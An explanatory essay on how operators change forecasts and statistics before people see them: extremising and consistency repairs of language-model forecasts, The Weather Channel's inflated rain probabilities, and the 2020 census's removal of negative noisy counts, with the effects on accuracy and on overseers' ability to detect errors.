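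*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built by an AI lab at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system runs OpenAI's o3 model ten times on each question, and each run does its own news search. A supervisor model then looks into disagreements between the runs. Finally, the system applies the fixed factor of √3.

On 498 questions from ForecastBench, the benchmark of real events, this last step lowered the Brier score of the ten-run average by 5.6%, from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Alur and colleagues took the factor from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to these questions. Fitting it would have lowered the score only slightly further, to 0.1071, while a factor learned from a different benchmark gave 0.1104.

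Alur and colleagues argue that moving forecasts away from 50% works because language models hedge towards 50%, probably as a result of training on human feedback. In one example, o3 was forecasting whether a swimming record would still stand a month later. It reached 98%, then subtracted a percentage point to allow for unknown risks. Changing the model's instructions did little to reduce the hedging. The largest improvements came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%, which have room to move. But Alur and colleagues warn that the adjustment makes a forecast worse if it is on the wrong side of 50%.

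A year later, Yuan and colleagues, including Alur, tried the same factor using GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions. The Brier score worsened by 1.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

The most likely explanation is that Alur and colleagues extremised an average of ten runs, whereas Yuan and colleagues' scores are for single runs. A single run contains random error, so if it gives 90% where the evidence supports 70%, extremising by a factor of √3 moves it to 98%. Averaging ten runs removes most of this error before extremising magnifies it. The random error also seems to have been larger in the later study. Averaging ten runs improved the Brier score by 6.6% in that study, which implies that individual runs typically differed from their average by about 10 percentage points. In the earlier study, the improvement was 3.6%, which implies a typical difference of about 7 points.

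Yuan and colleagues could have tested this explanation directly by applying the factor to their own ten-run average, but they did not. The studies also used different models and questions, and GPT-5.1 may hedge less than o3. The instructions are a less plausible cause, because Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that its score would penalise overconfidence, which should have encouraged hedging and made extremising more useful.

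A factor of √3 turns a forecast of 70% into 81%, which is an improvement only if those events happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint between the two. An operator can check this by collecting past forecasts near 70% and counting how many of the events happened. With 200 independent forecasts, chance would typically shift the observed rate by about 3 percentage points, so the check is feasible for a system that answers thousands of questions. The operator would need to repeat it after any change to the model or the number of runs.

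### A learned combination of fifteen models

Douven tested whether an operator could learn how to combine language models' forecasts instead of choosing a formula in advance. He asked 15 models without internet access for probabilities on 254 Manifold questions. The answers to older questions could have been in some models' training data, so he used 160 older questions to learn the combination and tested it on the 94 that resolved after every model's training cutoff.

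| Method | Brier score on the 94 test questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (one learned weight per model) | 0.241 |
| Small neural network | 0.264 |
| Plain average | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

Averaging the log-odds, which Douven describes as a mild form of extremising, did worse than the median and the plain average. The regression's score was 23% lower (better) than the plain average's, and also better than any individual model's. Douven attributes this to differences in the models' errors. The size of a model's weight correlated with how independent its errors were (0.48) and hardly at all with its accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative.

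Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than the plain average and the neural network and only slightly worse than the regression. The average was also no better than chance at ranking events that happened above events that didn't. Without access to news, the models gave probabilities away from 50% on questions they had little information about, so making the average more extreme would almost certainly have worsened its score.

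Much of the benefit of learning may therefore have come from moving forecasts back towards 50%. Douven also found a simple formula that scored 0.243 using only the difference between two models' forecasts, and it can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%. The regression beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from scoring much better on some of them, as would happen if it avoided a few confident mistakes. But the regression also ranked events better than the average did, so it had learned something besides moving forecasts towards 50%.

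### Forecasts that contradict each other

A contradictory set of forecasts always contains at least one error, whereas an extremised forecast can be right even if it looks wrong. If the operator repairs the contradictory set, they hide accurate information about the forecaster. In the election example, an overseer can work out before the vote that the forecasts of 0.40 for a win by at least 1% and 0.50 for a win by at least 5% are wrong by a total of at least 0.10, so at least one of them is wrong by 0.05 or more.

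A contradiction can also cost the forecaster money. If it traded at its stated probabilities, someone could pay it 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the candidate wins by at least 1%, and charge it 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the candidate wins by at least 5%. That person would come out at least 10 cents ahead, because whenever the second contract pays out, the first does too.

The simplest repair is *projection*, which replaces the forecasts with the closest set (the one with the smallest total of squared changes) that obeys the rules of probability. For the election pair, projection sets both forecasts to their average, 0.45. The table shows how this affects the errors under the two sets of true chances from the earlier example.

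| True chances | Errors before | Errors after | Total squared error before | Total squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 0.40 and 0.30 | 0 and 0.20 | 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.040 | 0.025 |

The total falls by the same amount in both cases. It must fall by at least 0.005 for any coherent set of true chances. In the second case, however, projection lowers the total by changing a forecast that was exactly right.

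Projection treats both forecasts as equally trustworthy because it ignores the reasoning behind them. Yuan and colleagues argue that an operator can do better with language models, which also write out their reasons. For example, one forecast may rest on disputes within the candidate's party and the other on general polling. A model given both sets of reasons can judge which forecast to adjust.

### A repair that uses the forecaster's reasons

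Yuan and colleagues built such a repair and tested it on questions that ForecastBench released between 10 May and 5 July 2026. Of these, 243 came from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets such as economic statistics and share prices. For training, the team used only questions whose outcomes were known before March 2026. They also restricted GPT-5.1's searches to material from before each question's release date and blocked prediction-market sites.

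For each question, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote several related ones. These covered the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next, among others. A language model then rejected faulty groups of questions, and the team found no mistakes in the 150 approved groups they checked by hand. The average group contained about seven questions. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately, giving a probability and its reasons. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read the whole group and produced new probabilities. Its training weighted accuracy, consistency and closeness to the original forecasts about equally.

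The original forecasts contradicted each other. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but their sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points. For larger sets of alternatives, it was typically off by about 47 points. After the repair, these errors fell to about 7 and 15 points. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.1517 to 0.1375.

GPT-5.1 was also less accurate when asked about the opposite event, with a Brier score of 0.1765. A coherent forecaster would get the same score on both versions, because the probability that an event happens determines the probability that it doesn't. The accuracy of the answer therefore depended on how the operator worded the question, and nobody who saw only one version would have noticed. The repair improved the score on the opposite questions by 20%, to 0.1411.

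The table compares the full method with several alternatives. Each number is the change from the original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that don't add up to 1 | Probabilities in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained without a penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Given ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
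| Not shown the forecaster's reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to remove every contradiction | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Extremising by √3 | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |

No alternative matched the full method on both accuracy and consistency, but removing contradictions seems to contribute little to the accuracy. Training without a penalty for contradictions left about half of them in place and gave essentially the same Brier score. So did replacing the related questions with repeated runs of one question. Withholding the forecaster's reasons removed most of the accuracy gain but left the consistency gain almost intact. The difference in Brier score between the full method and a plain average of ten runs was not statistically significant.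 An operator who mainly wants accuracy could get much of the benefit by averaging several runs of the forecaster.

The two methods that removed every contradiction had opposite effects on accuracy. Projection improved the Brier score slightly. GPT-5.1, when told to make each cluster consistent, produced forecasts that were less accurate than the originals. It was given the questions and the original probabilities but not the reasons behind them, and it was invited to reassess each number instead of making the smallest possible change. An overseer who saw only the two sets of revised forecasts could not tell, before the outcomes were known, that one was more accurate than the original and the other less accurate.

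### Whether the overseer should see the contradiction

Contradictions are useful to an overseer partly because they can be found immediately. An overseer has to wait a year to measure the accuracy of a forecast about next year, but can check today whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Yuan and colleagues cite early studies in which language models failed this check and predicted that sports records would get worse over time. They report that *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) proposed using such checks to evaluate forecasters and found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

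That relationship is only useful if the operator hasn't already corrected the inconsistencies that the checks measure. GPT-5.1's repaired forecasts were perfectly consistent but less accurate than the ones they replaced, so passing the check after a repair is no evidence of quality. Even without a repair, a forecaster who knows nothing can always pass the simplest check by giving every event and its opposite a 50% chance. Failing that check is more informative, because it proves that there is an error and gives a minimum size for it.

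Repairing contradictory forecasts hides the minimum error that their contradiction implies. Projection turns 0.40 and 0.50 into 0.45 and 0.45, and it does the same to 0.30 and 0.60. At least one forecast was wrong by 0.05 or more in the first pair and by 0.15 or more in the second, but the overseer sees the same two numbers in both cases.

Disagreements can also show where to look for a mistake. In AIA Forecaster, the supervisor reads the ten runs' reasoning, identifies what they disagree about and searches for facts that would settle it. The system uses the supervisor's new forecast only when the supervisor is highly confident in the change. This gave a Brier score of 0.1125, slightly better than the plain average's 0.1140. A supervisor that only read and merged the ten answers scored worse, at 0.1168, and Alur and colleagues found that models given this task gave too much weight to outliers.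 A human overseer could use a contradiction in the same way as the searching supervisor, for example by checking whether the two election forecasts relied on different polls.

Most people who act on forecasts still need a single consistent set. Yuan and colleagues' system produced more than 11,000 forecasts for the test questions and their variants, and one overseer could not read every contradiction in a system that large. The operator could display the repaired forecasts, store the originals, and alert the overseer when a repair moves a forecast by more than, say, 10 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues don't report whether forecasts in badly contradictory clusters were less accurate than the rest, so an operator would have to choose the threshold by comparing past contradictions with what happened.

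## Rain probabilities changed before viewers see them

Operators push forecasts towards 0% or 100% and fix contradictions between them partly to make the forecasts more accurate. The Weather Channel, a US television network and website, instead changed the chances of rain it displayed because of how viewers would react. It avoided displaying 50%, and it displayed 20% when the chance of rain was closer to 5%. The forecasts came from ordinary weather models and statistical programs, and human forecasters edited the ones for the next few days.

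### The reasons the company gave

In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver described two habits of commercial weather forecasters. *Accuracy versus perceived accuracy* (Cook, 2012) quotes the main passage. The forecasters worry that a 50% chance of rain will look "wishy-washy", so they flip a coin and display 40% or 60% instead. They also exaggerate small chances, for example by reporting 20% when they predict 5%. Silver's explanation is that people notice unexpected rain more than unexpected sun. They blame the forecaster if rain ruins a picnic, but treat unexpected sun as a bonus.

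A reader of the blog Econlib (2014) posted a longer extract, in which Silver writes that The Weather Channel deliberately raised low chances of rain and was willing to admit it. Bruce Rose, a meteorologist and software designer at the company, told him that it would "probably be in trouble" if its forecasts had "zero bias in precipitation".

### What 169,000 forecasts showed

The Weather Channel did not archive its forecasts, so anyone who wanted to check them had to save them as they appeared. For *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) saved them daily for 14 months, from November 2004 to January 2006. They collected 169,163 forecasts for 42 US locations, made from the same day to nine days ahead, and compared them with hourly records from nearby weather stations.

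Same-day forecasts of a 40% to 90% chance of rain were well calibrated, but forecasts of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 100% were not. The company displayed 20% most often, in 4,930 of 17,338 forecasts, and rain followed only 5.5% of the time. If the true chance had been 20%, the rate would almost certainly have been between 18.5% and 21.5%. Displaying 5.5% in those forecasts would have improved the Brier score for all same-day forecasts from 0.095 to about 0.089.

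Bickel and Kim suggest that the company's editing software caused the errors in the low chances of rain. Forecasters changed the description of the weather rather than the percentages, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. The cutoff for a dry forecast was 29%, and the program seemed to treat all chances on the dry side of it as nearly the same.

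This account rests on correspondence with Rose in December 2007, so Rose is the source for both an accidental explanation and a deliberate one. Both could be true if the software produced the bias and the company kept it because it was convenient. But the evidence that the company raised low chances on purpose comes from Silver's reporting. Bickel and Kim compared displayed values with the weather, not with raw outputs, so their comparison can show that a value is wrong but not how it became wrong.

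The company avoided 50% most clearly in forecasts for more than six days ahead, which people rarely edited. Eight days ahead, it displayed a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. In same-day forecasts, it displayed 50% more often than 60%, so Silver's description fits the long-range forecasts much better than the short-range ones. The pattern doesn't look like the result of a coin flip, because that would have moved as many forecasts to 40% as to 60%, and the company displayed 40% only 1,255 times at eight days.

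### A larger study of three providers

*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) repeated the exercise with 12.8 million forecasts for 734 weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010. The forecasts came from The Weather Channel, the US government's National Weather Service and CustomWeather, a company in San Francisco. According to the study, The Weather Channel intentionally avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed viewers would think the forecaster didn't know. But rain fell in only about 22% of the daytime periods, so a 50% forecast means that rain is more than twice as likely as average.

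*What's the chance of rain?*, a set of conversion tables based on the study, lists how often rain followed each figure that The Weather Channel displayed. These are the numbers for the Northeast from April to September.

| Displayed chance | How often it rained, next-day forecasts | How often it rained, eight-day forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 17% |
| 10% | 4% | 21% |
| 20% | 11% | 26% |
| 30% | 31% | 27% |
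| 40% | 52% | 31% |
| 50% | 59% | 33% |
| 60% | 73% | 36% |
| 70% | 87% | Too few forecasts |
| 80% | 90% | Too few forecasts |
| 90% | 91% | Too few forecasts |
| 100% | 96% | Too few forecasts |

The next-day forecasts overstated low chances of rain and understated most of the others. These errors nearly cancelled across the country. In the warm season, the average next-day chance was 22.5% and rain fell 21.8% of the time, so someone who checked only the overall bias would have found almost nothing wrong. But when the displayed chance was 20%, rain fell between 7% of the time, in the West, and 12%, in the Central region.

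Eight days ahead, the displayed chances of rain ranged from 0% to 60%, but the actual frequency of rain ranged only from 17% to 36%. If the 60% forecasts had been accurate 50% forecasts that were changed before display, rain would have followed half the time. It followed 36% of the time, so moving numbers away from 50% was a small part of the problem. Most of the error came from computer guidance that was far too confident about distant days.

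Silver contrasts The Weather Channel with the National Weather Service, whose forecasts he calls well calibrated. Bickel and colleagues found that the Service's forecasts were more skilful than the Channel's, but that most of its percentages failed a strict test of calibration. In the warm season, its next-day forecasts averaged an 18.9% chance of rain, and rain fell 22.0% of the time. The Service showed no number when the chance was 0%, and usually none when it was 10%. The researchers counted these blanks as 0%, as they thought most users would, which probably explains part of the gap between forecast and observed rain.

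CustomWeather displayed its chances of rain in steps of one percentage point. In most cases, it rained more often after a given percentage than after the one just below it, so even differences this small were informative, although the next-day forecasts were too low on average. This was true only up to six days ahead. Beyond that, the company's forecasts barely distinguished wet days from dry ones.

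### What a raised chance costs a viewer

Suppose a market trader can cover her stall for $10, and rain on an uncovered stall does $100 of damage. If the chance of rain is p, leaving the stall uncovered costs her $100 × p on average, so she should cover it whenever p is above 10%. In general, a precaution is worth taking when the chance of the event is higher than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents.

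If the display shows 20% and the real chance is 5.5%, she covers her stall when she shouldn't. Over 100 such days she spends $1,000 to avoid $550 of damage, a loss of $4.50 a day. The Weather Channel displayed 20% in 28% of its same-day forecasts, or about 104 days a year, so trusting that number would cost her about $470 a year.

How much other traders lose depends on what it costs them to cover a stall. Someone who can do it for $3 should do so at either percentage, and someone who would pay $30 should not do so at either, so the change costs them nothing. Only traders whose cover costs between $5.50 and $20 make a worse decision, and they lose at most $14.50 a day. If traders' costs were spread evenly from $0 to $100, the average loss would be $1.05 a day. Showing 60% instead of 50% would cost the same group an average of $0.50 a day.

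Each of these averages is $100 times half the increase in the expected Brier score. Displaying 20% instead of 5.5% adds 0.145², or 0.021, to the score, and half of that, 0.0105, times $100 is $1.05. The Brier score therefore summarizes fairly well what a wrong probability costs a mixed group of users, but it may not show that a few of them lose a lot.

Ordinary rounding to the nearest 10% does much less harm. It adds only about 0.0008 to the Brier score on average, which costs these traders about 4 cents a day. It costs more for people who have a lot to lose and can protect it cheaply. A trader who can cover her stall for $2 should do so when the chance of rain is 4%, but if the display rounds that to 0%, she will see no reason to.

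### When hourly and daily chances seem to clash

The previous section treated contradictory forecasts as proof of an error, but two rain probabilities can look contradictory simply because the display doesn't show what they cover.

Suppose each of six hours has a 10% chance of rain. If the hours are independent, the chance that all six stay dry is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so the chance of rain at some point is 47%. If they are fully dependent, so that it rains in all six hours or in none, that chance is 10%. Real weather is usually somewhere in between, because a passing front tends to bring several wet hours in a row. A viewer can't work out the chance of rain over the whole period from the hourly numbers alone.

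The chance of rain over a period can never be lower than the chance for any hour within it. The economist Bryan Caplan complained in Econlib's *Meteorological Impossibilities* that The Weather Channel broke this rule. Its forecast for Oakton, Virginia, gave a 60% chance of rain for the day, 60% for several evening hours and 70% for 7 p.m.

Caplan first thought that the hourly and daily chances of rain could all be 60% if rain in one hour meant rain in all of them, or if rain in one hour ruled out rain in the others. Minutes later he corrected himself, because the second explanation fails. If the chance of rain at 6 p.m. is 60%, any chance that 6 p.m. stays dry and it rains at 7 p.m. adds to that 60%, so the chance for the day is higher. The figures can match only if rain in one hour means rain in all of them, or if this is nearly true and the figures are rounded.

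The Weather Channel's procedure explains the match. Bickel and Kim report that its daytime figure was the highest hourly chance between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. This rule is correct only if the hours are fully dependent. For six independent hours at 10% each, it would give 10%, but the chance of rain in at least one of them is 47%. The rule can make a daily chance too low but never too high, so it can't explain why the company's low chances were exaggerated.

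If the 7 p.m. hour had counted, taking the highest hour would have given 70%, not 60%. But if the company still used the same window in 2014, the hour starting at 7 p.m. fell just outside it, and the two numbers were consistent. Several of Caplan's readers raised another possibility, that the company updated its hourly forecasts more often than its daily ones. Providers also define a day differently. Weatherzone, for instance, counts rain until 9 a.m. the next day. The National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability* applies each percentage to a stated period and to any given point in the forecast area. If a display showed the hours covered and the time of the last update, viewers could tell a real contradiction from an apparent one.

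### Testing the defence

Unexpected rain often hurts people more than unexpected sun, which is the usual defence of raising low chances. But people can allow for this themselves. The trader who risks $100 of damage to save $10 already acts at a 10% chance of rain instead of 50%. If the provider also raises the number, the same difference in harm is counted twice.

The defence is stronger if viewers ignore small chances. Suppose a trader can cover her stall for $2 but treats a 5.5% chance of rain as zero. Displaying 20% gets her to cover it, which saves her $3.50 a day on average. Some experiments have also found that distorting displayed confidence levels can improve decisions. But displaying 20% also costs the trader with the $10 cover $4.50 a day on average, and the provider doesn't know who is watching.

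A provider could instead give the advice openly: "5% chance of rain, but cover anything that rain would ruin." This would help the trader who ignores small chances without misleading the other trader. But it would protect the provider less from complaints when it rains, and Rose's remark to Silver was about trouble for the company, not losses for viewers.

A commenter on Cook's post makes the better argument that when a model gives an extremely low chance of rain, the main risk is that the model is wrong, so a somewhat higher number is more realistic. This is a good reason not to display 0%, since in the Northeast it rained after 2% of next-day forecasts of 0%. But it can't justify displaying 20% for forecasts that were followed by rain 5.5% of the time, because that 5.5% already includes the days when the model was wrong.

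Raising low chances can also lead viewers to distrust the accurate ones. Another commenter, who cycled to work, thought forecasters exaggerated so much that only chances above 60% were worth worrying about. Anyone who applied that rule to The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts would have ignored chances of 40% and 50%, which were well calibrated. The conversion tables offer a better correction, but they give only averages, so a viewer can't use them to work out whether today's 20% began as 2% or 12%.

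There seems to be no reliable public evidence on whether The Weather Channel was still altering its chances of rain in 2025 or 2026, and the two studies' data end in October 2010. AccuWeather, a competitor, tells users in *Answering TikTok* to take its percentages "at face value", which explains what the percentages mean but doesn't show that they are calibrated.

Forecasters still face this pressure. The Irish Times' *Person caught in downpour while cutting the grass among complaints* (2026) reports a complaint to Met Éireann, Ireland's national weather service, about heavy rain after a forecast chance of less than 5%. Rain on one such day isn't evidence of a bad forecast, and checking whether chances that low are accurate would take several hundred days with similar forecasts.

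## Census counts below zero

The US Census Bureau protected privacy in the 2020 census with a statistical algorithm, not AI. The case is useful because the Bureau computed valid negative numbers, removed them before publication and publicly explained why. The Bureau is the operator here, and the overseers include demographers, judges and the state officials who draw voting districts.

US law forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that would let a reader identify the data a particular person supplied. From 1990 to 2010 it relied largely on swapping, which exchanges some households' records with those of similar households elsewhere. The Bureau then experimented on its own 2010 tables and concluded that modern computers could reconstruct individual records from them, according to *Consistency of Data Products and Formal Privacy Methods for the 2020 Census* (2022), a report by JASON,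 a group of scientists who advise the US government. For 2020 it switched to *differential privacy*, which limits how much the published results can depend on any one person. Roughly, if one person's answers changed, every possible set of results would still be nearly as likely as before. The Bureau did this by adding random noise to its counts.

### From noisy counts to whole people

*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the algorithm, called TopDown, in detail. It has two phases. In the first, the Bureau counts people with various combinations of characteristics at six levels, from the country down to the census block, and adds noise, a random whole number, to almost every count. The noise comes from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, so it is as likely to lower a count as to raise it. Suppose exactly one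 43-year-old woman lives in a block and the noise is −2. The noisy count of 43-year-old women is then −1, and a reader can't tell whether the true number is 0, 1 or more.

The second phase is the post-processing:

1. Starting with the country as a whole, a program finds the non-negative numbers closest to the noisy counts, giving more weight to counts with less noise.
2. It rounds these to whole numbers without breaking the totals.
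3. It repeats both steps for the states, which must add up to the national figures, then for the counties within each state, and so on down to the blocks.

A few numbers get no noise. These include the population of each state, which determines how many seats it gets in the House of Representatives, and the number of homes in each block.

The program outputs a list with one record per person because the Bureau's software for making tables requires that format. The list can't represent a negative count, just as some trading screens couldn't show a negative price. The Bureau also considered its readers. *Postprocessing, Consistency, and the Challenges of Negative Numbers*, a Bureau newsletter for data users, explains that the noisy figures, including the negative ones, have "high statistical value" because the noise is unbiased, but that publishing them "would be confusing for most census data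 users".

### What clipping does to a total

Suppose that 1,000 blocks have no members of some ethnic group, and the Bureau adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each zero count. The table compares the noisy counts with the same counts after clipping.

| | Noisy counts | Negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Average count per block (truth: 0) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average size of the error in one block | 1.6 | 0.8 |
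| Sum over all 1,000 blocks (truth: 0) | About 0, give or take 63 | About 800, give or take 37 |

Setting negative counts to zero halves the error in a typical block because a true count, unlike a forecaster's best weight, can't be negative. But the negative errors no longer cancel the positive ones, so the total is about 800 too high. The average excess per block is the noise's standard deviation divided by √(2π), so doubling the noise would double the excess.

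If the total for the group is fixed, other places must lose those 800 people. A city with 10,000 members of the group would drop to 9,200 if it had to supply them all.

The Bureau's actual procedure is more complex than clipping and distorts the counts much less. It finds the closest non-negative counts that add up to the required total. In this example, it subtracts the same amount from every count and sets anything below zero to zero, using whatever amount makes the results add up to that total. If everyone else in the group lives in one city, the amount is about 5. All but about seven of the empty blocks then show zero, and the city loses about 5 people instead of 800. If the others live in 100 large towns, each town loses about 2 people, and the empty blocks gain about 190 in all. The procedure still shifts people from large places to small ones, but the number shifted depends on how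 the population is spread.

In an early version of TopDown, post-processing distorted the figures much more than the privacy noise did, according to the newsletter. It added people to small areas and removed them from larger ones. The Bureau corrected this mainly by working in several passes, setting each area's total population first and then fitting the details to it. JASON reports that the average error in a county's population fell from 76.5 people in test data from October 2019 to 1.3 at the final settings. Part of that improvement came from using less noise.

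### Small places gain and large places lose

The Bureau had asked JASON to study whether its tables would be consistent with one another. JASON built a simplified version of the algorithm and ran it many times on the number of Hispanic adults in each US county, to separate the effect of post-processing from the effect of the noise. With a noise standard deviation of 38, fairly typical of the real system, the counts tended to come out too high in counties with fewer than 38 Hispanic adults and came out very slightly too low in counties with more.

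JASON also used a standard deviation of 200 to make the pattern easier to see. In Lancaster County, Virginia, which had 67 Hispanic adults, noise that large takes the count below zero in more than a third of runs. Setting those negative counts to zero would, by itself, raise the average count to about 118. In Fairfax County, which had 187,160, the errors were symmetric because no plausible noise could bring the count near zero. JASON warned that the Bureau's full method had extra safeguards and would probably show less bias.

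Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2023) tested the full method in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*. The Bureau had run its final system on the 2010 census as a demonstration and released both the noisy counts and the post-processed ones. Swapping had left every block's total population unchanged in 2010, so the researchers could check both sets against the numbers the Bureau had recorded.

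The noisy counts were off by an average of 39.1 people per block, and the post-processed counts were off by 4.9. Since half of all populated blocks had 23 people or fewer, the noisy counts were nearly useless for a single block. The post-processed error was about as large as the error from missing people or counting them twice, which the Bureau estimates at about 5.5 people per block.

Post-processing can remove so much noise because most of the true counts are zero. For every block, the Bureau measured counts for 2,016 combinations of race, ethnicity, age group and type of housing. In a block of 23 people, at least 1,993 of the true counts must be zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, changing each negative count to zero separately would add about 1,600 people to the block. Adjusting the counts together, so that none is negative and the blocks add up to the total for the larger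 area containing them, removes most of these false people.

The method still overcounted small blocks and small voting districts by 2 or 3 people on average and undercounted large ones. The average bias for racial and ethnic groups was close to zero almost everywhere.

The errors also tended to repeat. Kenny and colleagues compared two runs of the system, each with fresh noise. The correlation between errors in the two runs was 0.45 for the population of blocks and 0.63 for the number of adults in towns and cities; purely random errors would be uncorrelated. The researchers squared the second figure and estimated that about 40% of the variance was systematic. That seems too low, because if each town's error is a fixed part plus fresh noise, the correlation itself is the systematic share, about 60%. A demographer who treats these errors as random will therefore be too confident about totals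 that combine many similar towns.

Kenny and colleagues conclude that post-processing greatly improved the data and that the noisy counts alone are not accurate enough for policy decisions. Removing the negative numbers was a great help to anyone who needed the population of one small place.

### A design that made the noise worse

The comparison makes post-processing look better than it is, however, because the Bureau never designed the noisy counts for people to read. John Abowd was the Bureau's chief scientist and one of the executives who set the requirements for the 2020 system. In *Noisy Measurements Are Important* (2023), he calls the ban on negative counts "the accuracy culprit", but argues that the design of the published tables matters more than the noisy counts do.

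The redistricting tables contain about 1.5 billion separate statistics. To produce them, the Bureau added noise to about 16 billion, because a list of individual people requires a number for every combination of characteristics, including combinations that no table shows. All of these measurements share a limited *privacy-loss budget*, and halving the portion that goes to a set of counts doubles the variance of their noise. The Bureau gave the largest portion to the 2,016 detailed counts. Requiring a list of whole people therefore made the raw outputs noisier, in addition to removing negative numbers at the end.

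Abowd describes an alternative in which the Bureau uses the whole privacy budget on the 262 counts it publishes for each area and does very little post-processing. Many counts would be negative, but the privacy method would not bias any of them, and the Bureau could state a margin of error for each. The blocks in a voting district might then add up to a figure precise enough for a court. The Bureau has already come close to this in another 2020 census product, a set of detailed population tables. Nearly all of its 500 million statistics are the noisy measurements themselves, published with margins of error. That product gives less detail where the figures would be too imprecise. The redistricting tables could not do this because the states had been promised every figure for every block.

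There is a good argument for post-processing. Abowd notes that it kept more than 90% of true zeros at zero. A table that shows −2, 3 and 1 members of a group in three empty blocks is unbiased, but zeros would be more useful to an official looking for where the group lives.

The bias also occurs without differential privacy. According to Abowd, statisticians in England and Wales used a different kind of noise for their 2021 census, then removed negative values and held the totals fixed. Their small counts are slightly too high and their large ones slightly too low.

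### How the noisy counts came out

The Bureau published the redistricting data in August 2021 without the noisy counts behind them. At a workshop in December 2019, a member of its team had raised the possibility of releasing these counts, and 62 researchers asked for them in an open letter in August 2021. JASON also recommended their release in January 2022. Justin Phillips then filed a freedom of information request and sued when the Bureau refused it.

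The Bureau released a demonstration version in April 2023 and the *Noisy Measurement File* for the redistricting data on 15 June. A much larger file, for tables on age and households, followed in October. McCartan, Simko and Imai (2023), in *Making Differential Privacy Work for Census Data Users*, present the release as following the letter, the request and the lawsuit. Abowd says the Bureau had already agreed to publish and the delay was technical. The Bureau's internal files mixed the noisy counts with confidential data, so staff had to write new software to separate them. The lawsuit did produce a firm deadline, but in January 2024 a judge found persuasive evidence that the Bureau had intended to release the counts well before Phillips asked, and denied him legal fees.

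Kenny and colleagues report that the Census Bureau deleted the raw noisy counts behind the demonstration data it released in August 2021, so nobody can now compare the two.

McCartan and colleagues found the 2023 release very hard to use:

- The documentation ran to about eight pages. The key to the codes, such as which number stood for female, was in undocumented program files elsewhere.
- Each row held a whole table squeezed into a single list of numbers, which standard statistical software can't analyse directly.
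- The same quantity appeared in several versions. For example, a user could estimate an area's Hispanic population from at least five sets of noisy counts, each giving a different answer.
- Above the level of the block, most areas in the file didn't match the ones in ordinary census tables.

The researchers solved these problems by experimenting with the data and writing their own conversion tools. They asked the Bureau to combine the versions into one best estimate for each statistic, with a margin of error. Abowd replied that the files were experimental, that outside researchers should raise money to build such tools, and that the Bureau was right to put planning for 2030 first.

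### Whether publishing both versions works

Releasing the noisy counts did not reduce privacy any further, because the Bureau's privacy accounting already covered all of them. It also gave outsiders a way to check the published figures. Kenny and colleagues could use exact block totals for 2010, but no such totals are public for 2020, so the noisy counts are the only unbiased public benchmark.

Whether the published or the noisy counts are better depends on the question. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people live in blocks with only one or two homes. The researcher can identify these blocks exactly because the Bureau adds no noise to the number of homes. If the published counts are 2 or 3 people too high in each block, as in the 2010 test, the total for 100 blocks will be 200 to 300 too high. The noisy total would typically be off by about 490, so the published counts are better.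 For 10,000 blocks, the published total would be 20,000 to 30,000 too high, while the noisy total would typically be off by only about 4,900. The noisy total becomes more accurate at a few hundred blocks.

If the Bureau publishes two sets of figures, each side in a dispute over a voting district could cite whichever version helps it, and a newspaper could print a negative population as proof of incompetence. The Bureau can limit this by naming one version as official and explaining what the other is for. JASON recommended publishing both at the same time, together with the program that converts one into the other. It also argued that the Bureau shouldn't withhold useful information just because some readers might misuse it.

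The remedy was therefore sound, but the Bureau applied it late and in a form that few people could use. The redistricting file came out 22 months after the redistricting data, when states had already held elections in the new districts. A state official checking a map in 2021 needed one unbiased estimate and a margin of error next to each published count. The Bureau instead released 16 billion numbers and an eight-page guide two years later.

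### The plan for 2030

The Bureau will probably publish no noisy counts from the next census. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, ordered that noise "shall not be used for any statistical product". The Department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) tells the Bureau to prefer *coarsening* (rounding or grouping figures) and to withhold figures only as a last resort. The ban also covers swapping, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), but it doesn't affect the 2020 data already published. The Bureau plans to release a demonstration product for 2030 in mid-2027. Its leaders expect to make decisions in 2028, according to Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026), an account of a public session with them.

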